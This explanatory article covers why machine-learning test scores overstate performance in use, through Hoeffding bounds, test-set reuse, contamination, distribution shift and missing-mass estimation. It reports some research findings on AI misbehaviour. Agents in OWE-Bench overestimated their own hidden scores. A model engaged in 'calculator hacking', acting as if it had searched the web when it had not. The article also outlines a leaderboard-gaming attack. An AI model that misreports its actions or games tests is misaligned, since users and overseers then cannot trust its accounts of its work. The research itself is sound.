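# Machine learning performance after deployment: why it falls short of test estimates and whether the gap can be bounded

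## What a test score estimates

In machine learning, developers fit a computer model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. An image classifier, for instance, learns from photographs that people have labelled and then labels new ones. Before releasing a model, developers usually measure how often it is wrong on labelled examples that they kept out of training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this splitting of the data the "one simple trick" that the field depends on. The score is often a poor guide to performance after release. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, found that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

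Test error is the share of wrong outputs on held-out labelled data. Deployment error is the share of wrong outputs in actual use, in a stated place and period. The deployment gap is deployment error minus test error. If an image classifier gets 200 of its 10,000 test images wrong, its test error is 2%. If it then gets 5% of images wrong during its first year at one company, its deployment error for that company and year is 5%, and the gap is 3 percentage points. The same classifier can have a different deployment error at another company or in another year. The gap can also be negative, when the cases in use are easier than those in the test.

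### What random sampling guarantees

Developers know the test error before release and want to know the deployment error. The standard argument for estimating the second from the first relies on sampling. Let P, the source distribution, stand for the whole process that produced the training and test data, including the cameras, the places and dates, the people who chose and labelled the images, and how often each kind of image appeared. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states the argument's two assumptions: the test cases are independent draws from one distribution, like repeated throws of the same die, and the new cases come from that distribution too.

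Under these assumptions, test images and future images are interchangeable, so the test error is unbiased. This means that its average over all the test sets that P might have produced equals the model's error on new cases from P. This holds only if developers fixed the model without consulting the test images.

A single test set can still be lucky or unlucky. Score each test image 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The scores behave like $n$ flips of a biased coin whose chance of heads is $R_P$, the true error on P, and the test error $\hat{R}$ is the observed share of heads. In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how far the two can drift apart, and the proof is short:

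1. For any $\lambda > 0$, the event $\hat{R} - R_P \ge \varepsilon$ is the same event as $e^{\lambda n(\hat{R} - R_P)} \ge e^{\lambda n \varepsilon}$. A non-negative quantity reaches a level $t$ with probability at most its mean divided by $t$ (Markov's inequality), so the probability of the event is at most the mean of the left-hand side divided by $e^{\lambda n \varepsilon}$.
2. Because the draws are independent, that mean is a product of $n$ separate means, one for each image.
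3. Each of these is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, since every score lies between 0 and 1 (Hoeffding's lemma).
4. The probability is therefore at most $e^{n\lambda^2/8 - \lambda n \varepsilon}$. The choice $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$ makes this as small as possible and leaves $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

The same reasoning limits errors in the other direction, so the chance of missing by $\varepsilon$ either way is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a tolerated risk $\delta$ gives

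$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 images and a risk of 5%, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0136, or about 1.4 points. The interval for the classifier runs from 0.6% to 3.4%. Halving its width would take four times as many images.

The 95% refers to the procedure of drawing test sets. At least 95 in 100 of the test sets that could be drawn from P give an interval that contains the true error, but the results from any one test set don't show whether its interval does.

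Hoeffding's interval is wider than necessary here because it must also hold for a classifier that is wrong half the time, where chance variation is greatest. The Clopper-Pearson interval, calculated exactly from the binomial distribution, is roughly 1.7% to 2.3%. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, used this exact method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 10,000 test images. The best classifier they tested was right on 98.4% of them, with an interval from 98.1% to 98.6%.

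Whichever formula one uses, the interval applies only to new random cases from P. The textbook's example is a language model trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter, where its accuracy may change dramatically. Testing it on ten million more sentences from the newspaper would give a more precise estimate of its accuracy on the newspaper, but not on Twitter.

Independence can also fail within the test set. Ten frames from one video provide little more information than one frame, since a classifier that misreads the first will probably misread the rest. Language-model tests have the same problem when several questions concern one passage of text. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adjusted standard errors, the usual measure of chance variation in an average, for such clusters and found that they can be more than three times as large as naive ones, which treat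 every question as independent. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a threefold increase is equivalent to losing eight-ninths of the questions.

### Estimates and bounds

The 2% figure is an estimate and carries no guarantee. A bound is a limit that the error stays under, with a stated probability, if stated assumptions hold. Someone concerned only that the classifier is worse than it looks can put the whole 5% risk on that side. The margin is then $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$, about 1.2 points, and the bound is 3.2%. This limits the error under P, and it limits deployment error only if the cases met in use also come from P.

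Two models with the same estimate can have very different bounds. A classifier that gets 2 of 100 images wrong also has a test error of 2%, but its Hoeffding bound is about 14%. With so few images, the choice of method matters too. The normal approximation gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, which includes negative error rates, which are impossible, while the exact interval runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the normal approximation for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

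In *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, Gorriz (2026) proposes that researchers with small and varied samples, as in brain imaging, should judge a model by an upper bound on its error instead of by its accuracy. Gorriz rates these bounds on coverage, which is how often the true error stays below the bound, and tightness, which is how close the bound is to the true error. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, an upper bound of 100% has perfect coverage but would be useless to a hospital.

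### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Calling test cases a sample assumes that they were drawn from a larger collection. Many language-model benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models, have no such collection because experts wrote the questions themselves. Miller's paper treats these questions as draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The paper distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance on "all potential test items similar to those included in the benchmark".

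The second needs wider intervals because it has an extra source of uncertainty. A language model may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so let $p_i$ be its chance of getting question $i$ right. With $n$ questions and $k$ runs of each, the average score varies around benchmark accuracy with variance

$$\frac{1}{nk}\cdot\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i).$$

The variance of an estimate of generalized accuracy also includes the variance of the $p_i$ between questions, divided by $n$, because other questions might have been easier or harder. Repeating the same questions reduces the variance from run to run, but only adding questions reduces this second term. An image classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image has no variance from run to run, so its benchmark accuracy on the 10,000 images is exactly 98%, with no interval. All the intervals calculated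 above are for its generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. One model can be reliably better on those questions without good evidence that it would be better on a new set. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but its intervals for benchmark accuracy were wider than necessary. A statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions.

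Tasks with similar average scores also differed in how much the results varied. A set of the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across runs of the same question, but their performance varied more between questions. Extra runs on the same questions would therefore improve predictions less for a new table problem than for a new logic problem.

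Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, and a model's users may ask other kinds. Similarity is also hard to judge by reading the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty ratings that question writers assigned were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. A separate NIST draft, AI 800-2, advises evaluators to report uncertainty and to avoid applying benchmark results beyond their intended scope, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

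### The gap as a sum

Recht and colleagues split the difference between two test scores into three parts: adaptation to the first test set, the difference between the two distributions, and sampling error. The deployment gap needs a longer version. Let Q, the deployment distribution, be the process that produces the cases met in use. Write $R_0$ for the model's error on Q at release, $R_t$ for its error on Q during the later period of interest, both scored on the task that the test set posed, and $D$ for the deployment error. Then

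$$D - \hat{R} = \underbrace{b + s}_{R_P - \hat{R}} + (R_0 - R_P) + (R_t - R_0) + (D - R_t),$$

where $b$ is the average amount by which reuse of the test set makes the score too low, and $s$ is the remaining luck of the draw.

| Part of the gap | Mechanism | What a bound requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of the test set, $b$ | Developers keep the model that scores best on particular test images | A limit on how much choosing went on, or a fresh test set |
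| Sampling error, $s$ | A finite test set has too many easy or hard cases by chance | Independent draws and a known sample size |
| Difference at release, $R_0 - R_P$ | Users' cases differ from the collected data | An assumption linking Q to P, or labelled cases from Q |
| Change since release, $R_t - R_0$ | People, equipment and definitions change | A limit on the pace of change, or newly labelled cases |
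| Difference in task, $D - R_t$ | People use the model for something other than what the test posed | Data on actual use and its results |

Sampling error has the most complete theory and is often the smallest part of the gap. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) applies the three-part split to systems that answer questions about a text, and describes the sampling part as typically small and well controlled.

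Differences between test conditions and real use can add a large amount of error. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a randomised trial in which members of the public consulted language models about medical scenarios. Given complete, doctor-written descriptions in a single prompt, the models failed to name the condition 5% of the time. The error rose to 17% with single prompts in patients' own words, and to 36% with back-and-forth conversation. When real users had to reach the answer with the model's help, it was 66%. Of the 61-point increase, 12 points came with the change to patients' wording, 19 with conversation and 30 with real users.

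The total comes from subtraction, but the shares are less certain. Raman and colleagues warn that changing the conditions in a different order might give different shares, and that the numbers may not apply in other settings. They use the figures only to rank which assumptions most need testing.

### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. To sort the possibilities, write X for the input and Y for its correct label. The probability of meeting a given pair factors in two ways, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out:

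$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

Each named type of shift changes one factor and leaves its partner alone.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the correct label for each input unchanged. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Suppose the classifier with 2% test error is wrong on 1% of day images and 11% of night images, and that 10% of the test images show night scenes. If half the images in deployment show night scenes, its error rises to 6%. That is far outside the Hoeffding interval, although the classifier is no worse on either kind of image.

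Label shift means that the frequency of the labels changes, while the inputs typical of each label do not. Suppose a classifier detects a skin disease present in 5% of test photographs, and is wrong on 21% of the diseased cases and 1% of the healthy ones. Its test error is 2%. At a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, and diseased and healthy skin look the same as in the test photographs, its error is 5%.

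Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and correct label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a program that sorts news into local and world. An article about a council election in Leeds is local news for a Leeds newspaper but world news for one in Toronto. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls concept shift perhaps the hardest of the three kinds of shift to adapt to, because the relation between input and label is what the model has tried to learn.

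Telling covariate shift from label shift requires some causal knowledge. At the skin clinic, a doubtful mark is more likely to be disease than the same mark in the test data, so P(Y | X) has changed even though the disease looks the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* points out that the choice between the two mostly depends on whether one assumes that the input causes the label or the reverse. Here the disease causes the mark, so label shift is the natural description.

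Some assumption linking P to Q is unavoidable. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) calls learning about one from the other "clearly impossible" if nothing links them. For example, a model with a 2% test error on P could be wrong on every output under Q.

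## Inflation from reused, leaked and selected test data

A test score can overstate a model's performance even when the cases it meets after deployment come from the same process that produced the test set. Hoeffding's bound requires developers to fix the model before they consult the test data. In practice, they often compare many models and release the one with the best test score, use earlier test scores to decide what to try next, or unknowingly train on some of the test items. Each of these makes the test error too low on average.

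### Choosing the best of many scores

Suppose a company tests 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 90% and each on its own random sample of 1,000 items. Each score has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/1000}$, or 0.95 percentage points. The scores are roughly normally distributed, and the highest of 100 independent normal draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring model therefore scores about 92.4% on average, 2.4 points above its true accuracy. Selecting the highest score causes this bias, and the same model would average 90% on fresh samples. Testing 10,000 models instead of 100 would add only a little over one point to the bias.

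Developers usually test all their models on the same items, which reduces the selection effect. An easy batch of items raises every score together, so it gives no model an advantage. If the scores of any two models have correlation $\rho$, the selection effect is multiplied by about $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. It would be zero if all 100 models made the same mistakes.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this overlap for 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. For equally accurate models, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors, which would reduce the 2.4 points in the example to 1.5.

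### When each model depends on earlier scores

For $k$ models fixed in advance, the chance that at least one score misses by $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the separate chances, $2ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The margin that covers all of them is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 test images and a risk of 5%, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.0 for 100 models and 2.5 for 10,000. It grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models, $k$.

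This argument fails when developers look at each score before building the next model. Different scores would have led them to different models, so the sum has to include every model that they might have tested. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how large the error can then become. Their attack on a competition with yes-or-no labels needs no knowledge of the task:

1. Submit $k$ random lists of labels.
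2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. Submit a final list that follows the majority of the kept lists on each item.

Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance on these items, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With $n = 4{,}000$ items and $k = 1{,}000$ random lists, the best single list would score about 52.6%, while the vote would score about 61%. On new items, both would be right half the time. The inflation from voting grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, much faster than the $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ inflation from choosing the best single list.

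Ordinary data analysis can inflate test scores even when nobody intends to cheat. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 attributes, all unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. No classifier could average better than 50% on new cases, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out cases because the analyst had already used them to choose the attributes.

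### Limiting what scores reveal

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, keeps the held-out data from the developers and answers questions such as "how accurate is this model?":

1. It computes the answer on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 1 point plus some random noise, it returns the training answer. The developers learn only that the two roughly agree.
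3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With this noise, replacing any one holdout item would hardly change the probabilities of the answers, a property called differential privacy. Developers therefore can't fit their models closely to individual items. If the holdout items are independent draws, then with a chosen probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen tolerance of the truth. The number of items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, but also with the budget.

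Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment with random labels, though with settings that the proof does not cover. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's constants for direct use. With those constants, answering 1,000 questions to within 5 points, with a budget of 10 and a risk of 5%, would take about 70 million holdout items. A model that memorises its training data would also use up the budget quickly, because its training and holdout scores would nearly always differ.

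Blum and Hardt's Ladder solves an easier problem. A competition leaderboard only has to show the best score so far:

1. The organiser fixes a step size, such as 1 point.
2. For each submission, the Ladder computes the error on the test set.
3. If this beats the previous best by more than the step, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise it shows the previous best again.

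Errors lie between 0 and 100%, so a step of 1 point allows only about 100 improvements. A short record of when they happened and what scores were published contains all the feedback a contestant received. This limits how many different models the feedback could have led to, which makes the sum over all possible models manageable again. With a suitable step, the published best score is off by at most the order of $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, however contestants choose their submissions. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee being off by less than the order of $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$.

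One drawback is that contestants get no score for a submission that fails to improve. They can also get around the limit by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee for this case, but the number of test items it requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### How much reuse matters in practice

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for this kind of overfitting in 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout the competition, and a private part that decides the final ranking. When the split is random, distribution shift can't cause the difference between a model's public and private scores.

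Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting. In 29 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within about 2 points, and public scores were too low about as often as too high. Of the other five, one had not split its data at random, one had recordings from only seven people, and three had a public or private set of about 200 items or fewer. In the four most popular accuracy competitions, one of which drew 35,000 submissions, the public and private scores of the top tenth of entries differed by about 1 point at most. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will reuse.

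The similarity of models is one explanation for why reusing test data led to little overfitting on Kaggle. Blum and Hardt suggest another, that people who only check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder, a method designed to limit such overfitting. Recht and colleagues also found little sign of it when they rebuilt the ImageNet test set. The Kaggle evidence applies less to developers who can test as often as they like, because Kaggle limits submissions and awards prizes on the private scores.

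Reusing a test set to choose a model is riskier when the set is small or clustered. In *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets*, Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) studied ALFRED, a benchmark in which simulated robots follow written instructions in household rooms. They chose their model's design by its success rate in validation rooms that were absent from the training data. Three additions raised that rate from 4.7% to 13.8%, compared with 12.55% for a rival model. In the test rooms, which were also new, their model succeeded 8.57% of the time and the rival 15.43%.

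Kim and colleagues suspect they fitted their design to the look of the validation rooms. Some of the reversal may be chance, since retraining the same model from a different random start could move its success rate by about 3 points. Adding more tasks in the same rooms would not have helped much, because tasks that share a room, like frames from one video, add little new information. They also suspect that such reversals are common but rarely published, because researchers who can test repeatedly keep changing the model until its test score is good.

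### Agents that test their own work

AI agents now do much of this tuning. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. An agent had 4 to 18 hours per task and could develop its solution using provided cases or other evidence. An isolated program then scored the final submission on hidden cases. Each model attempted each task eight times. A score of 0 represents the starting solution, and 100 represents an estimate of the best attainable.

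On the 21 tasks where both scores were available, submissions averaged 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones. Cole and colleagues call this difference the deployment gap, although the hidden cases are still a test, not actual use. Some hidden cases also differ from the provided ones by design. On the nine tasks where both sets were drawn the same way, the difference averaged 10.6 points, and on five of them it was at most 3.1. This average is a better measure of fitting to known cases, but it may still overstate the effect in ordinary engineering, because the benchmark's builders rejected tasks on which leading agents already did well.

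The agents underestimated the drop. Asked afterwards to forecast both scores from each run's log, they expected a difference of 5.5 points and overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points on average. Their 80% intervals contained the hidden score in only 55% of runs. When both sets of cases were drawn the same way, the agents expected about a fifth of the actual difference.

More checking on the same cases did not help. On two tasks, Cole and colleagues allowed another hour of work on finished solutions, with either a neutral instruction or an instruction to validate every change on the provided cases. The hidden scores of the two groups differed by 0.1 points. The provided cases were more useful for choosing between solutions. Picking the attempt that scored highest on them, out of eight, raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half the gain from a perfect choice.

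### Leakage and contamination

Leakage occurs when a model benefits in testing from information that it won't have in use. For example, if a hospital's data contain several scans of each patient, a random split puts some of a patient's scans in the training set and others in the test set. The model can then score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have documented leakage across many scientific fields.

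Language models have a similar problem called contamination, in which benchmark questions or answers end up in the training text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the developers of a family of open-source models searched their training data for runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that matched benchmark items. They removed 197,149 matches from 88,625 documents. Such a search misses paraphrased or translated items.

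The effect on scores can be small. *IronLLM* (2026) reports that when the developers of another model removed the overlapping items from benchmarks, most of its scores changed by no more than 2.5 points, and several rose slightly. But the effect varies between models, as *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out, so one can't correct a leaderboard by subtracting the same amount from every model's score. Even a recently published test may contain overlapping items.

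A more serious case involved SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix real problems in open-source software. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes using one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce details of some task descriptions or their official fixes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter missing from the task description, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from a later version of the software.

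Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much remembered answers inflated scores in total. Flawed tests also lowered scores. Of 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, at least 59.4% had flawed tests or descriptions, and many of the tests rejected correct solutions.

### Sequestered tests

One remedy for contamination is a sequestered test, in which an independent body keeps the items secret and runs the models itself. NIST (2026) launched such a programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July. Organisations supply unpublished data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST scores them all the same way. The programme started with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the tests are on controlling quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor devices (641 trials), checking genetic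 variants (10,000 trials) and recognising public safety events (3,000 trials).

Developers cannot train on test items that stay secret. Secrecy does not remove sampling error, though, so the top model on a long leaderboard will still tend to look better than it is. NIST publishes the scores, so developers who can submit repeatedly could also adapt their models to them, as in Blum and Hardt's attack. Limits on submissions, such as the ALFRED server's limit of one per account per week, slow this down.

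Secrecy also doesn't make the test cases resemble the cases met in use. NIST tells readers in its *FAQs* not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. The organisations that supply the data get a better guide to performance in use, because they learn how the models perform on their own task and on data they chose.

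## The part of the environment that no dataset contains

Developers who test a model only once, on secret data, can still release it into situations that nobody collected data on. Every dataset is finite, while new cases keep arising on roads, in hospitals and in conversations. Whether this makes test scores too optimistic depends on how people chose the test cases.

### What a random sample misses

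If developers could draw their test set at random from Q, the process that produces the cases a model is used on, test error would on average equal the error on Q, however varied the environment.

A single test set can still give a misleading estimate of how often a rare failure occurs. Suppose a classifier misreads road signs half covered by snow, and this happens once in 50,000 cases. The chance that a test set of 10,000 cases contains no such failure is $(1-1/50{,}000)^{10{,}000}$, or about 82%. The other 18% of test sets contain at least one, so they show a rate at least five times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but developers usually have only one test set, and it will probably show a rate of zero.

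It is easier to estimate a model's total error than to list all the ways it fails. A model with 1,000 kinds of failure, each occurring once in 50,000 cases, would have a total error of 2%. A random test set of 10,000 cases would contain about 200 failures, which is a good estimate of the total, but they would come from only about 180 of the 1,000 kinds. If the developers fixed those 180 kinds, the model would score perfectly on that test set, but its error in use would fall by less than a fifth.

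Engineers of driverless cars face this problem when they look for hazards on the road, fix them and look again. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if a large share of hazards are of very rare kinds (a heavy tail), finding enough of them before release may cost too much.

### When collection biases the average

Few test sets are random samples from Q. Developers often photograph what is nearby, download what search engines rank first, or drop images that are hard to label. If this leaves out cases that the model gets wrong, test error is too low even on average. For example, if a model has a deployment error of 5%, and each case it gets wrong is half as likely to enter the test set as a case it gets right, its test error will average $0.025/(0.025+0.95)$, or 2.6%.

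The way test cases are selected can also make a test harder than ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI test called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real users' prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. A model should fail more often on these prompts than in ordinary use, so test scores are not always optimistic. Such tests help developers find weaknesses, but they are poor forecasts. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change only 54% of the time.

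More data does not correct a biased selection. Kawano, Li and Parker showed this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), using PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated every response from a language model. Because all the ratings exist, the true averages are known. The researchers drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear, much as when a company uses complaints to choose which conversations to review. The samples made the models look worse than they were. Larger samples had about the same bias, and their 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

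### Can an image test set be representative?

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that representative image test sets are implausible in many domains:

1. The population of interest is every image that the model could receive. A conservative lower limit on the number of different 1200 × 1200 photographs that a camera could take is $10^{400}$.
2. Nobody can list these images, so nobody can draw from the list at random. Dataset builders instead choose some classes and fill each with images from cameras or search engines. Survey researchers call this quota sampling, and it is less reliable than random sampling.
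3. Let $N$ be the number of images in the population, $n$ the number in the test set, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the model's right-or-wrong scores, and $\rho$ the correlation between an image being in the test set and the model being right about it. The mean squared error of the measured accuracy is then approximately

$$E[\rho^2]\cdot\frac{N-n}{n}\cdot\sigma^2.$$

4. The test set cannot reveal $\rho$, because that depends on the model's results on the images left out. In the worst case, the whole expression is about $\sigma^2$, whatever the size of the test set.

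Goldman and Tsotsos set $\rho$ to about 0.1 as an illustration. A test set containing half of all images would then be no more accurate than a random sample of 100, which has a typical error of up to 5 points. They conclude that getting within 5 points requires testing on half of all images.

That conclusion is too strong. Their own limit on $\rho$ is $\sqrt{n/(N-n)}$ for test sets smaller than half the population, so it falls as the test set becomes a smaller share of the population. For a billion images out of $10^{20}$, the limit is about 0.000003, which makes a correlation of 0.1 impossible. The formula shows that a non-random test set cannot rule out a large error, but not that the error is large.

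Goldman and Tsotsos limit their argument to uses where someone must show that a failure rate is below a threshold, and recommend studying how the model reaches its decisions instead. They concede an exception for a hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year. If its X-rays change little from year to year, these serve as a random sample of that hospital's images, though not of other hospitals'.

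The same approach works for any system that records its inputs. It works even when the number of possible images is astronomical, because the precision of a random sample depends on the sample's size and hardly at all on the population's. Kawano and colleagues recommend treating all the conversations a system handled in some period as the population, and giving each a known chance of being graded. They cite Pinterest, which uses daily random samples to estimate the prevalence of content that breaks its rules.

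This measures a system already in use. Before release, developers can use inputs given to an earlier model. Williams and colleagues took random ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next response. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these responses to forecast the rate after release. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

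The largest miss for the GPT-5.4 model was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Such large misses came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, which suggests that the old conversations represented the new ones fairly well. Overall, however, the forecasts were only about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, because many of the rates had hardly changed.

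Sampling the deployment stream answers Goldman and Tsotsos only for the present, because new features or world events can change what people ask. The ChatGPT sample also excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

### Estimating the missing mass

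Even when nobody can sample Q, the training data contain evidence of how much of P is missing from them. This missing mass is the probability that the next case from P is of a kind absent from the data. In 1953, I. J. Good published what is now called the Good–Turing estimate of this probability.

Set aside one of $n$ images and check whether its kind appears among the others. It is new exactly when its kind appears only once in the whole set. Doing this for every image in turn gives the share that would have been new if they had arrived last:

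$$\hat{M} = \frac{N_1}{n},$$

where $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why this works, let $p_j$ be the probability of kind $j$. The chance of seeing it exactly once in $n$ draws is $np_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}$. Summing over all kinds and dividing by $n$ gives

$$E\left[\frac{N_1}{n}\right] = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}.$$

Each term is the chance that the first $n-1$ images miss kind $j$ and the next image shows it. The sum is therefore the expected missing mass after $n-1$ images. One more image lowers this by at most $1/n$ on average, so the estimate is almost unbiased.

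Suppose 10,000 training images include 300 kinds that each appear exactly once. The estimated missing mass is 300/10,000, or 3%. If the classifier is wrong on 50% of images of unseen kinds and 2% of the rest, its error on P is $0.03 \times 0.5 + 0.97 \times 0.02$, or about 3.4%.

This does not necessarily cause a deployment gap. If the test set were drawn at random from P, about 3% of its images would also be of kinds absent from the training data, and test error would average 3.4%. A gap of 1.4 points appears if the test set contains only familiar kinds, which could happen if labellers discarded every image that fitted none of their categories.

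The estimate itself is uncertain. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its mean squared error in the worst case is between $0.608/n$ and $0.617/n$, which means a typical error of about 0.8 points for 10,000 images. A guarantee needs a wider margin. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give one that holds for any distribution with probability $1-\gamma$:

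$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 images and a risk of 5%, the margin is 5.1 points, so the missing mass could be as high as 8.1%. If the classifier were wrong on every image of an unseen kind, its error could be about 10%.

A margin in percentage points gives little reassurance about rare disasters. If the data lack only the snow-covered sign and contain every other kind many times, the estimate is zero, but the true missing mass is 0.002%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that no method can reliably estimate the missing mass with a small error relative to its size without assumptions about the distribution.

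The result also depends on what counts as a kind. If two photographs are of the same kind only when every pixel matches, nearly all 10,000 images are unique and the missing mass is close to 100%. If the only kinds are "day" and "night", it is close to zero. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) instead treats an image as unseen if no earlier image is within a chosen distance of it. In *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, Yi (2026) studied a related quantity, the chance that a new case is similar to one already seen a given number of times. Yi proved that the worst-case error of the natural estimate is of the same order as with exact matches if researchers choose the definition of similarity in advance. A useful definition would group images on which the model performs similarly.

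Finally, the 3% applies only to P. If a model is trained on wildlife photographs from Norway, new species might rarely appear in later photographs from there, but nearly every species in photographs from Kenya would be new.

### No free lunch outside the training data

The 50% error on unseen kinds in the example was an assumption. The true figure depends on how much familiar kinds help in predicting new ones. Knowing other people's birthdays gives almost no help in guessing yours. Kalai and colleagues extend a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) to show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a language model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, the first stage of its training. New dog breeds are easier for an image classifier because they look like other dogs.

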